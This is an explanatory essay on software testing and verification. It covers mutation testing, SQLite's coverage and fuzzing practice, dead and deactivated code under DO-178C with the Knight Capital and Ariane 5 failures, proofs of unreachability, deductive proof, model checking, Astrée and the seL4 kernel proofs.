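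A test with no oracle can run every line, but it kills only mutants that crash or never finish. Mutation testing can also expose faults that MC/DC misses, such as the one that made the pump give a dose at alarm level 2. One mutant would give doses only below level 2. It behaves differently from the original only at level 2, so only a test at that level can kill it. The tester then has to look up what should happen there. The pump is required to give no dose, but the original program gives one, which reveals the fault.

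Mutation testing helps expose a fault only if the tester takes the expected output from the requirement. A tester who copies the program's current output instead would kill the mutant but leave the fault in place. Mutation testing also can't reveal missing code, because it only alters code that exists. The pump's software has no reservoir check, so no mutant can be made by removing one.

Some mutants can't be killed. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the count equals 10. A mutant that stops when the count is at least 10 does the same thing. No general procedure can identify all such *equivalent mutants*, so someone has to inspect the survivors or make an assumption about them. In their 2014 study, Inozemtseva and Holmes counted every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent, which was 35% of the mutants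 for Apache POI. Some of those probably survived because of real gaps in the tests.

The computing time required is another obstacle, since the tool may have to run the tests on tens of thousands of mutants. It is also uncertain how well planted changes represent real mistakes. Earlier studies found that suites that kill more mutants tend to find more real faults, and the results for the 231 Java faults are consistent with this. But for faults in machine-written code, Hamidi and colleagues found that counting killed mutants had almost no advantage over measuring ordinary coverage.

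### SQLite

SQLite, a small database library built into other programs, may be the best-known software outside aviation whose developers claim full MC/DC. They count about 156,000 lines of code in the 2023 version and 590 times as much test code. The tests cover every branch of the core, though not of some extensions, and the developers run about 248 million tests before a release.

SQLite's developers use coverage much as the aviation standard DO-178C intends. They measure it by compiling the program with extra instructions that record which branches ran. Because those instructions change the program, the developers call this run "a test of the test suite". They then compile the version users will get, rerun all the tests and compare the outputs. A difference means a fault in SQLite or in the compiler, and over the years they have found faults in three major compilers. DO-178C addresses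 a similar risk at level A by requiring developers to verify any code the compiler or linker adds that they can't trace directly to the source.

The MC/DC claim is open to question. The developers measure branch coverage of the machine code and argue that in C this is very nearly the same as MC/DC, because C stops evaluating a decision once the outcome is settled. They add special checks for decisions that test several bits at once. Chilenski and Kurtz showed that the two criteria are not equivalent in general. In the alarm example, the tests TTF, FTT and TFF take every branch both ways. But a program that ignored A and computed "B or C" would pass all three, because the only test in which A is false also has C true. MC/DC would require FTF, which exposes the mistake.

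The developers also use mutation testing, which can close much of this gap. A script changes each branch instruction so that the program always jumps or never jumps, then checks that at least one test fails. If the script forced A to be true, only a test like FTF would reveal it. The developers exempt branches that only make the program faster, such as one in a function that speeds up table lookups, because SQLite would still give correct answers without them.

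Other people still found many faults in SQLite. In 2014 Michal Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop, a tool for *fuzzing*, or running a program on very large numbers of generated inputs. It keeps any input that makes the program behave in a new way and mutates it further. In SQLite, it mostly found internal consistency checks that failed under obscure circumstances, but also a fair number of crashes and a few wrong results. The developers then adopted fuzzing, and since 2018 they have run a fuzzer that alters the query and the database file together, testing at least 500 million cases a day. Fuzzing by outsiders now leads to almost no reports.

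Fuzzers usually look for crashes and similar obvious signs, so they can miss wrong answers. The researcher Manuel Rigger addressed this with SQLancer, a tool with its own oracles for checking answers. One of its methods picks a row in a database, builds a query that should return that row, and reports a fault if the row is missing. SQLite's developers say Rigger found many wrong answers, mostly in obscure data type conversions and often in features they had not yet released.

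Google announced in November 2024 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, which the developers fixed before it reached an official release. The error was in an optional extension, so it is evidence of the limits of SQLite's testing as a whole, but not of the limits of full coverage of the core.

SQLite's developers came to see a tension between MC/DC and resistance to attack. Careful programmers add checks for situations that should never occur, and no test can make such a check evaluate to both true and false. A team that needs 100% coverage therefore has a reason to leave those checks out, and a fuzzer may then find one of the situations they would have caught. SQLite's developers keep the checks and mark them so that the coverage tool ignores them.

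Most of the computing time for SQLite's tests now goes to fuzzing. The developers still maintain full test coverage of the core, though they find it laborious and doubt that it would be worthwhile for a typical application. This coverage lets them quickly fix a fault that a fuzzer finds, with little risk of breaking something else unnoticed.

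## Why does dead code matter, and how is its absence shown?

Code that no test ran may be legitimate code that the testers overlooked, or leftover code that should not have shipped. DO-178C names the main cases separately because each needs a different response.

### Dead, deactivated, extraneous and untested code

These lines from an imaginary fuel controller contain one example of each:

```c
void old_lamp_test(void) { flash_lamp(3); }      // dead: nothing calls it

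void every_cycle(void) {
    if (fuel_temp < -40) heater_on();            // untested: no test was this cold
    if (model == FREIGHTER) check_cargo_tank();  // deactivated on passenger aircraft
    send_to_log(fuel_temp);                      // extraneous: no requirement for a log
}
```

*Dead code* is code that ends up in the executable program through a development error, traces to no requirement, and cannot run in any configuration used in service. The old lamp test is dead code if a developer replaced it and forgot to delete it. Code traces to a requirement if documents link the two. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes how engineers refine system requirements into software requirements, programmers turn the most detailed of these into source code, and a compiler turns that into the program the computer runs.

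*Extraneous code* is any code that traces to no requirement, whether or not it can run. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) explains that DO-178C introduced the term, which includes dead code. The logging line is extraneous but not dead. Since every test runs it, a coverage tool marks it as covered, and only tracing reveals that no requirement calls for it.

*Deactivated code* is there on purpose and does trace to a requirement. Some of it runs only in certain configurations, like the cargo tank check, and some is not meant to run in any, like the unused functions of a library. According to Pothon, developers have to plan for deactivated code from the start and design a mechanism that stops it from running by accident. The FAA notes that under the previous edition, some developers checked only this mechanism and not the deactivated code itself. DO-178C makes clear that the code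 must also comply, though it allows less verification for code that is not meant to run in any configuration.

The heater line is ordinary required code that the tests missed.

NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software*, however, applies "dead" to any code, function or configuration that is not used, and to code that runs but whose result is never used. By that definition, the cargo tank check would be dead code on a passenger aircraft. Anyone who claims a program has no dead code should therefore say which definition they mean.

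### How idle code can start running

Code can't cause a failure unless it runs, but unused code may start running later, in conditions that nobody tested. This could happen if an airline converts a passenger aircraft into a freighter and changes the stored model setting.

A random bit flip in hardware, called a *single event upset* in DO-178C, could also change that setting. If the program stores "passenger" as 0 and "freighter" as 1, one flipped bit would switch on the cargo tank check. Designers can make this much less likely by choosing two values that differ in every bit, such as 01010101 and 10101010, and treating any other value as an error. Even the old lamp test could run if an upset changed the address of the processor's next instruction. MITRE's *Dead Code Elimination* adds that an attacker might force dead code to execute.

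Programmers can also reactivate old code by reusing the flag that once switched it on, as happened at the US broker Knight Capital.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its order router ran code that the company had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

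The router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. A function called Power Peg had done this until 2003. It counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards, although it was still "present and callable".

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated it. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

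On 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg, which never stopped sending orders because its count no longer worked. The router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

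In DO-178C's terms, which the SEC did not use, Power Peg was extraneous code because it served no current requirement, but it was not dead code because it could still run. From 2003 to 2012 it resembled deactivated code, but without the protection and testing that DO-178C requires. No tests of the new version could have exposed the problem, because that version did not contain the old code. A claim that code is absent therefore has to cover the software installed on every machine.

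### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

On its first flight, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the ignition sequence began. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in code that had no purpose after liftoff.

The code aligned the rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its position and movement. Alignment gives meaningful results only before lift-off, but on the earlier Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight. This let the launch crew restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

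Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A value related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the most that the program's 16-bit integer could hold. The developers had found seven variables at risk of such an error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it would stay within its limits. The error shut down the backup unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, the active unit, which ran identical software. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

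This code ran on every flight, so it was neither dead nor deactivated. It was not strictly extraneous either, because it traced to a requirement, although that requirement had no purpose on Ariane 5. A coverage tool would not have flagged it, because the faulty conversion runs without error in a test at Ariane 4 speeds.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the failure. It also recommended that no software function run in flight unless it is needed. That rule goes further than tracing code to requirements, because someone also has to ask whether each requirement still applies.

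### What to do about code that no test ran

In 2011 Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, listed four explanations for gaps in coverage and the action that each calls for. Here they are, applied to the fuel controller:

| Explanation | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No test is cold enough to switch on the heater | Write a test from the requirement |
| Missing requirement | The program has to switch the heater off at 60 °C, and does, but nobody wrote this down | Add the requirement, then test it |
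| Dead code | The old lamp test | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | The cargo tank check on a passenger aircraft | Show that it runs in some configuration; under DO-178C, also prevent accidental activation |

A developer in a hurry may be tempted to keep leftover code by writing a requirement to match it, which makes the code look necessary. DO-178C makes this harder by requiring developers to justify any requirement that goes beyond what the system's designers asked for, and to send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. A developer could also avoid deleting the code by wrongly calling it "deactivated", so the FAA tells its engineers to check that developers have classified such code correctly.

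Deleting code carries some risk too, so NASA advises developers to first make sure that nothing else uses it, especially in software that several projects share. Deleting code late also means repeating some tests. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* recommends weighing the pros and cons of leaving unused code in place, while DO-178C says to remove dead code.

Once every gap has an explanation and tracing has found no extraneous code, the developer can claim that the program contains no unexplained code, but this doesn't show that the explained code behaves as intended. The fault that made the infusion pump give an extra dose at alarm level 2 was in code the pump needed. In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook*, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) considered all the ways requirements, design, source code and the final program can be inconsistent. For most of them, neither coverage analysis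 of the source code nor coverage analysis of the compiled program is guaranteed to find the fault.

### How can anyone show that a line is unreachable?

To classify code as dead, a developer has to know that it cannot run, and tests that never reach it don't establish this. Suppose $x$ is a whole number from 0 to $2^{32}-1$ in these two lines:

```c
if (x == 2863311530) open_valve();             // runs for one value of x
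if ((x * (x + 1)) % 2 == 1) open_valve();      // never runs
```

A million random tests have a 99.98% chance of never opening the valve, so a coverage tool would most likely report the same gap for both lines. But only the first line can open the valve. The second opens it only if $x(x+1)$ is odd, and that product is always even because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. If the product is too big for 32 bits, the computer drops the leading bits, which doesn't affect whether the number is odd.

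No general procedure can decide whether a line is reachable. If we take any program $M$ and add a line that runs after $M$ finishes, the new line is reachable exactly when $M$ stops. A procedure that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem. Proofs are still possible for many particular programs.

*Static analysis* tools examine a program without running it, so developers can use them early in a project. The simplest approach is to map which functions can call which others. If no chain of calls leads from the program's starting points to a function, that function cannot run unless the hardware malfunctions. The map is harder to draw when a program looks up the function to call in a table, because a sound tool has to include every function the table might contain.

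Other tools track the values that each variable could have. If a sensor supplies a 10-bit number, its reading is between 0 and 1,023, so a branch that runs only when twice the reading exceeds 3,000 is unreachable, because the doubled value is at most 2,046. A sound tool may overestimate the range of possible values but never underestimates it. Any line it proves unreachable therefore is unreachable, but it will sometimes miss unreachable lines. A tool that tracked only ranges could not settle the $x(x+1)$ example, but one that also analysed odd and even values of $x$ separately could.

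A model checker explores every state that a model of the program can reach. If it finds a way to reach an untested line, it gives the tester the inputs for the missing test. If it explores every state without reaching the line, the line is unreachable in the model. Large programs often have too many states for this, so some tools search only a fixed number of steps. A search of 1,000 steps would miss a branch that runs only when a counter overflows on the 65,536th step.

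These proofs also depend on assumptions about the program's surroundings. If an engineer replaces the 10-bit sensor with a 12-bit one, readings can go up to 4,095 and the branch that was proved unreachable can run.

### Code that the compiler adds

The processor runs machine code that a compiler makes from the programmer's source code, and the two may not correspond line by line. For example, if a programmer writes `readings[i] = t;` to store a temperature in a list, compilers for some languages add a check that position $i$ exists, with a branch to an error routine if it doesn't. A single test with a valid $i$ covers the source line completely but doesn't execute the error branch. LDRA's *Object Code Verification and Objective A7 9* gives this kind of check as an example of machine code that developers cannot trace directly to the source.

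Developers of level A software have had to verify such code since 1992, but DO-178B left the task out of its tables of objectives, and people often misunderstood the task. DO-178C includes it in the tables and extends it from compilers to linkers, which join compiled pieces into one program, and to other tools that generate code. Pothon notes that the standard still doesn't specify exactly what the verification should involve. One accepted approach is to compile representative samples of the source code and account for any extra branches or side effects in the compiled code. Because linkers run after the compiler, Pothon considers examining the compiler's output alone no longer enough.

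Object-oriented languages such as C++ and Java make the problem larger. Programs in these languages often choose which version of a function to call at run time, using a table that the compiler builds. The table does not appear in the source, so source coverage cannot show whether the tests used every entry. DO-178C's objective for untraceable code applies only at level A, but Chilenski and Kurtz concluded that programs with these features may need a combination of source and machine code analysis at levels B and C as well.

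Some compilers leave dead code out of the executable program, but the code stays in the source and could return to the executable if someone changed the compiler's settings. DO-178C allows extraneous source code to remain only if the developer shows that it is absent from the executable program and has procedures to keep it out of later releases.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not reached

Nobody can analyse every path through a large program, but testers can estimate how likely the next test is to take a new one. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised the method for use in codebreaking, and ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied it to fuzzing, treating each input as a captured animal and the path it takes through the program as the animal's species.

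Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 20 of them took paths that no other input took. Write $f_1$ for the number of these one-off paths and $n$ for the number of inputs. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00002,$$

or one in 50,000. To see why, imagine shuffling the million inputs and running them again. The last input discovers a new path only if it is one of those 20, which has a probability of 20 in a million. The next input after that should have about the same chance.

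In one campaign in *STADS*, the estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. Böhme treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, since the vulnerability would have to lie on a new path. A tester could set an acceptable level in advance and stop when the estimate falls below it.

A low estimate does not show that the remaining code is unreachable. At an estimate of 0.8 in a million, the next ten million inputs might still find about eight new paths. The estimate can be zero, if each path the fuzzer has seen has been followed by at least two inputs, while the fuzzer has still missed a line that runs for only one value of $x$.

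The shuffling argument also assumes that the fuzzer generates every input in the same way. Many fuzzers, including American Fuzzy Lop, build new inputs from earlier ones, so the order of the inputs matters and the estimate may be wrong. A fault can also lie on a path the fuzzer has already run. In the infusion pump, alarm levels 1 and 2 led to the same code, so a fuzzer that had tried level 1 would not count level 2 as new.

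Finally, the estimate applies to the fuzzer's own inputs, which may differ greatly from the operational profile or from what an attacker would try. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the claim to attackers with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. An attacker who can read the code can find the number 2863311530 without a fuzzer.

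## How does a formal proof cover inputs that were never run?

The proof that $x(x+1)$ is never odd covers four billion values of $x$ without trying any of them. *Formal verification* applies this kind of reasoning to whole programs. Such a proof works on the program's text and treats the inputs as unknowns, so it covers every input that its assumptions allow.

### A loop that works for every n

This C function returns the largest of $n$ sensor readings, which C numbers from `a[0]` to `a[n-1]`:

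```c
int largest(const int a[], int n) {
    int m = a[0];
    int i = 1;
    while (i < n) {
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return m;
}
```

With 100 readings of 32 bits each, it has $2^{3200}$ possible inputs, and $n$ can vary too.

The specification has two parts. The *precondition*, which the caller must guarantee, is that $n$ is at least 1 and the list holds $n$ readings. The *postcondition*, which the function must then satisfy, is that the result $m$ is at least as large as every reading and equals one of them. Both conditions on $m$ are necessary, because a function that always returned the largest possible integer would satisfy the first, and one that always returned `a[0]` would satisfy the second.

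The loop is the hard part, because it can run any number of times. The proof handles it with a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop's test, `i < n`. Here the invariant is

$$1 \le i \le n, \qquad m \ge a[j] \text{ for every } j < i, \qquad m = a[j] \text{ for some } j < i,$$

where $j$ counts from 0. In words, $m$ is the largest of the first $i$ readings. The proof takes three steps.

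1. **The invariant is true at the start.** The program sets $i$ to 1 and $m$ to `a[0]`, which is the largest of the first one readings. The precondition guarantees that $1 \le n$.
2. **Each pass through the loop keeps it true.** Suppose the invariant holds and $i < n$, so `a[i]` is a real reading. If `a[i]` is greater than $m$, the program copies it into $m$, which is then larger than all the earlier readings. If not, $m$ is already at least as large as `a[i]` and stays as it is. Either way, $m$ is now the largest of the first $i+1$ readings. Adding 1 to $i$ makes the invariant true again, and $i$ is still at most $n$.
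3. **When the loop ends, the invariant gives the postcondition.** The loop ends only when $i < n$ is false. Since $i \le n$, $i$ must equal $n$, so $m$ is the largest of all $n$ readings.

Step 1 shows that the invariant holds the first time the program reaches the test, and step 2 shows that if it holds one time, it holds the next. By mathematical induction, the invariant holds however often the loop runs. No step depends on a particular $n$ or reading.

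So far the proof shows only that the answer is right if the function returns. It does return, because $n - i$ starts at $n - 1$, drops by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

Suppose the programmer had started with $m = 0$ and $i = 0$ instead. The function would still be right whenever at least one reading was zero or above, so tests in a warm laboratory would find no error. In a freezer, with every reading negative, it would wrongly return 0. The proof fails at step 1, because $m$ has to equal one of the readings examined so far and the program hasn't examined any. Choosing a different invariant wouldn't help, because no valid proof can show that an incorrect program is correct.

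Step 2 also assumes that if `a[i]` is not greater than $m$, then $m$ is at least as large as `a[i]`. That is true of whole numbers, but C's floating-point numbers include a value called "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. If someone switched the function to floating-point readings and a broken sensor delivered this value first, the function would return it however hot the other sensors were. Anyone redoing the proof would find that step 2 no longer works.

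### Putting small proofs together

This style of argument is *deductive verification*. Its basic unit is the *Hoare triple*, named after Tony Hoare and written $\{P\}\,S\,\{Q\}$. It means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the code $S$ runs, the postcondition $Q$ is true afterwards. Triples chain together because the postcondition of one piece of code can serve as the precondition of the next. Once someone has proved `largest`, the proof of any code that calls it can use its precondition and postcondition without examining the loop again.

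Deductive proof can establish any property that people can write in the logic, for any number of inputs and states, but someone has to find the invariants. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 80% of the properties proved about the design of seL4, the core of an operating system, were about preserving invariants. The proof needed more than 150 invariants. One is that if an object in memory refers to a second object, the kernel can trace back from the second to the first. The kernel relies on this when it deletes an object, because it has to clear every reference that would otherwise point to nothing.

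### Searching every state

*Model checking* needs no invariants from the user. A model of a level crossing, for example, might have a barrier that is up, moving or down, a light that is on or off, and a train that is away, approaching or crossing, which makes 18 combinations. The model checker starts from the initial state and repeatedly adds every state the system can reach in one step, until it finds no new ones. The resulting set of states acts as an invariant. If no state in it combines a crossing train with a raised barrier, then no run of the model ever will, even an infinite one.

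Adding a single 32-bit counter to the crossing could multiply the number of states by 4.3 billion, so some tools search only a fixed number of steps. This method, called *bounded model checking*, still treats the inputs as unknowns. According to *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the user gets either a concrete input and path that break the property or a guarantee that the property holds for all feasible executions within the bound.

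With a bound of ten passes through the loop, such a check of `largest` would cover every possible combination of values for up to 11 readings, which no test campaign could do. It would not cover 12 or more readings. But if the machine has only eight sensors, the loop never makes more than seven passes, so the bounded check covers every input the machine can produce, as a full proof would.

### How intervals catch every error of one kind

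*Abstract interpretation* gives up exactness instead of length. The analyser runs through the program once for all inputs, replacing each variable's value with a description of the values it might have. The simplest description is an interval. Suppose a sensor supplies a reading from 0 to 1,023:

```c
d = reading - 512;                   // d is in [-512, 511]
speed = k / d;                       // alarm: the interval contains 0

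if (reverse) d = -1; else d = 1;     // d is in [-1, 1]
speed = k / d;                       // alarm: the interval contains 0
```

The first alarm is real, because a reading of 512 makes the program divide by zero. The second is false. When the two branches meet, the analyser needs one interval that contains both $-1$ and 1, and any such interval also contains 0, which $d$ never equals.

A sound analyser can't make the opposite mistake and miss a real division by zero, because its interval for $d$ at the division contains every value that $d$ can have there in any possible run. If some run would divide by zero, zero is in the interval and the analyser raises an alarm. A more precise analysis could keep the two branches apart and show that neither divides by zero.

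An analyser that followed a loop counter through $[0,0]$, $[0,1]$, $[0,2]$ and so on might never finish. To avoid this, the analyser switches to a much wider interval after a few rounds, a step known as *widening*, and then tightens the result. For a loop that counts up from 0 while `i < 1000`, it might widen the interval to "0 or more". Inside the loop the test limits $i$ to 999, so adding 1 gives at most 1,000, and the analyser tightens the interval to $[0, 1000]$, a loop invariant it has found without help.

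### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

Astrée, a tool from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, checks C programs in this way for run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and reading beyond the end of a list. According to the school's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software had no such errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

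A sound tool can avoid missing errors simply by flagging every operation in the program, so the difficulty is in avoiding false alarms. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) estimate that a false alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines would leave several person-years of manual work. They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They then traced the alarms to their causes and refined the analyser until none remained. One refinement tracks relations of the form $\pm X \pm Y \le c$ between pairs of variables. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) also reports no false alarms for Airbus control software of up to a million lines.

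Astrée also has to account for rounding. The École Normale Supérieure gives a short program that adds 1 to a large number, subtracts 1 from the same large number, stores both results in a 32-bit format and prints the difference. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728, so an analyser that used exact arithmetic would be wrong about what the program does.

This precision comes from specialising in one family of programs. Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or request memory as they run, and it is imprecise on many of the programs it accepts. The analyst must also enter the range of values that the hardware can supply. Such a tool is designed to detect errors like the overflow that destroyed Ariane 5, but it could have reported no errors if the analyst had entered Ariane 4's speeds.

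The absence of run-time errors also doesn't mean that the aircraft will fly properly. The A340 fuel computers chose the wrong unit as the healthier one, which can happen without a run-time error such as division by zero.

### Doesn't undecidability rule this out?

Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general procedure can find conclusive test sets or unreachable lines. For the same reason, no procedure can decide for every program and specification whether the program meets the specification. People sometimes conclude from this that software verification is impossible.

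The theorem rules out a single procedure that settles every case, but individual cases can still be proved, as the half-page proof of `largest` shows. Each method gets around the theorem by giving something up. Deductive proof needs people to supply the invariants, bounded model checking stops at a limit, and Astrée may raise an alarm when it can't determine whether an error is possible.

Developers can also write a program so that its properties are easier to prove. If nobody can prove that a search loop ends, its author can add a counter that stops it after 1,000 passes. The loop is then certain to end. Before the software is used in a reactor, the author should decide what the program does if the search has found nothing by then.

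The seL4 team designed its kernel with the proof in mind. Most calls to the kernel first check the request without changing anything, then carry it out in a phase that can't fail, so the proof doesn't have to cover half-finished work that the kernel must undo. The kernel also keeps interrupts off except at a few chosen points, which avoids most of the enormous number of orders in which steps could otherwise interleave. The size of the specification also matters. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that verification effort grows roughly with the square of that size.

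### Why have a machine check the proof?

A careful reader can check the proof of `largest` in a few minutes. The original correctness proof of seL4 ran to 200,000 lines, or 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that built the kernel. Reviewers would miss mistakes in a document of that length, just as they miss them in code.

A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a large proof checker that also helps people build proofs. Only its small core can mark a statement as proved, so a mistake elsewhere in the tool can't turn a false statement into a theorem. Isabelle can export a proof for a separate, simple program to check again. It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this point to proofs written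 by AI.

Machine checking also shows which parts of a proof a code change has broken, so the seL4 team reruns its proofs after every change, much as other teams rerun their tests. Isabelle users can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" and continue, but the gap stays visible. The team removed the last "sorry" from the correctness proof on 29 July 2009.

A checker does not establish whether the theorem is the one people needed. If the specification of `largest` had left out the second half of its postcondition, the checker would have accepted a proof that a function always returning the largest possible integer meets the specification.

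### From the proof to the device

The proof of `largest` is about symbols on a page, while the thing that has to work is a chip wired to some sensors. Everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running system is the *trusted computing base*. For `largest`, it would include:

- **The specification.** If a disconnected sensor reports 32,767, the plant may need the largest believable reading, which is a different function.
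- **The meaning of the source code.** The proof assumes a particular reading of C, a language whose official definition is ambiguous in places.
- **The compiler.** It could translate a correct loop into machine code that skips the last reading.
- **The hardware.** A chip may not behave as its manual describes, or another device may overwrite $m$ in memory.
- **The proof checker.** It could accept a step that doesn't follow.

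After verification, engineers have to trust a shorter list like this one instead of many thousands of lines of code. They can shorten the list further by also proving some of its items, which the seL4 project has done more thoroughly than almost any other.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. A fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. The US defence research agency DARPA has used it in autonomous aircraft, and the Chinese manufacturer NIO has used it in electric cars since 2024.

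The proof links several descriptions of the kernel, from a short statement of what it does down to the machine code. Each link is a *refinement*: the more detailed description does only what the one above it allows. If the specification never lets a program write to memory it has no right to, then neither does the design, the C code or the machine code. Klein and colleagues give the effort for each part:

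| Part of the proof | What it shows | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Security properties | A kernel that meets the specification, set up correctly, stops programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission | 4.1 |
| Specification to design | The detailed design does only what the specification allows | 8 |
| Design to C code | The C code does only what the design allows | 3 |
| C code to machine code | The compiled kernel does what the C code says | 2 |

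The security row addresses an old complaint about formal proof, that it shows only that the code is no worse than its specification. The team couldn't prove that the specification captures everything users want, because those wants aren't written in logic, but they could prove that it has particular properties users care about.

Most such properties automatically carry over from a specification to any implementation that refines it, but secrecy doesn't. If a specification allows either of two behaviours, the implementation's behaviour could depend on a secret and so reveal it. The team had to rewrite the specification to remove such choices, which took about a year and a half of one person's time.

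For the last row, the team did not verify the compiler, GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that GCC's output matches the C code. In 2014 this worked for all the C functions in the original proof at a modest level of optimisation, but for only 79% of functions at the level normally used. The tool relies on two automatic solvers that give somewhat weaker assurance than Isabelle. The other approach is to prove the compiler itself correct, as the developers of CompCert did.

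Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving that the C code meets the specification took about 20. Nine of those went into reusable tools and methods, and Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take only six. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C at the time, so Kleppmann calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a working day.

Later changes to the code can also require a lot of work on the proof. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

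The proof shows that the verified code never crashes, loops forever or reads past the end of a list, whatever requests other programs send it.

### What the proofs take for granted

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions behind these guarantees:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors), which handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
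- The hardware works as the model describes, and the kernel manages its caches correctly. A cache is a small, fast copy of part of the memory.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.
- The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The team argued for this partly by hand, so a human mistake is possible.
- For secrecy only, information leaks through no channel that the model leaves out. This assumption is known to be false, because one program can learn about another by timing its own work.

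The foundation adds that the logic must be consistent and the checker must have checked this proof correctly, but it advises anyone who is worried to look at the other items first. That seems right, because many people have used and examined Isabelle's core for decades, while the assembly code has had manual review and tests.

### seL4 in 2026

The verified kernel has grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines, and the proofs to well over a million. The proofs apply only to particular configurations of the kernel. They cover a single processor core, and proofs for several cores are still in progress. On 64-bit Arm processors, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the security proofs are now complete. On Intel processors, the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the correctness proof but no security proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the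 machine-code proof only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, so users of other processors still have to trust their compiler.

A version for systems, such as those in cars, that mix critical and less critical tasks limits how much processor time each task can take. It now has a correctness proof on RISC-V. Work on the proof exposed several faults, which the developers fixed.

According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but people have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a more serious defect, a crash that other programs could trigger even in some verified configurations. The crash came from cache maintenance, which the proofs assume works correctly.

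## Where can formally verified software still fail?

A machine-checked proof rules out the failures its theorem covers only if everything in the trusted computing base is correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for errors in the trusted computing bases of three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so the service can continue if one server crashes. The servers coordinate through a *protocol*, a set of rules for exchanging messages, and programmers often get such protocols wrong.

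The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, testing it and comparing the systems with one another. They found 16 defects: 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, 2 in specifications and 3 in verification tools. They found none in the protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol defects, and mature unverified systems have many of them. Three prototypes are not enough to establish how common such defects are, but the results show where to look for them.

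### Specifications that are too weak, impossible or wrong

If the specification of `largest` required only a result at least as large as every reading, a function that always returned the largest possible integer would satisfy it. A temperature alarm that relied on this function would sound constantly. One test with readings of 3, 5 and 4 would expose the mistake if the tester expected 5.

IronFleet's specification had a similar weakness. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a client that gets no reply may resend its request. Programs that use such a server generally rely on each request taking effect only once, since a repeated payment request could otherwise result in two payments. IronFleet did discard repeats, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The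 developers replied that they already knew about the omission and had never meant to guarantee this behaviour. They added a comment to the code to make that clear.

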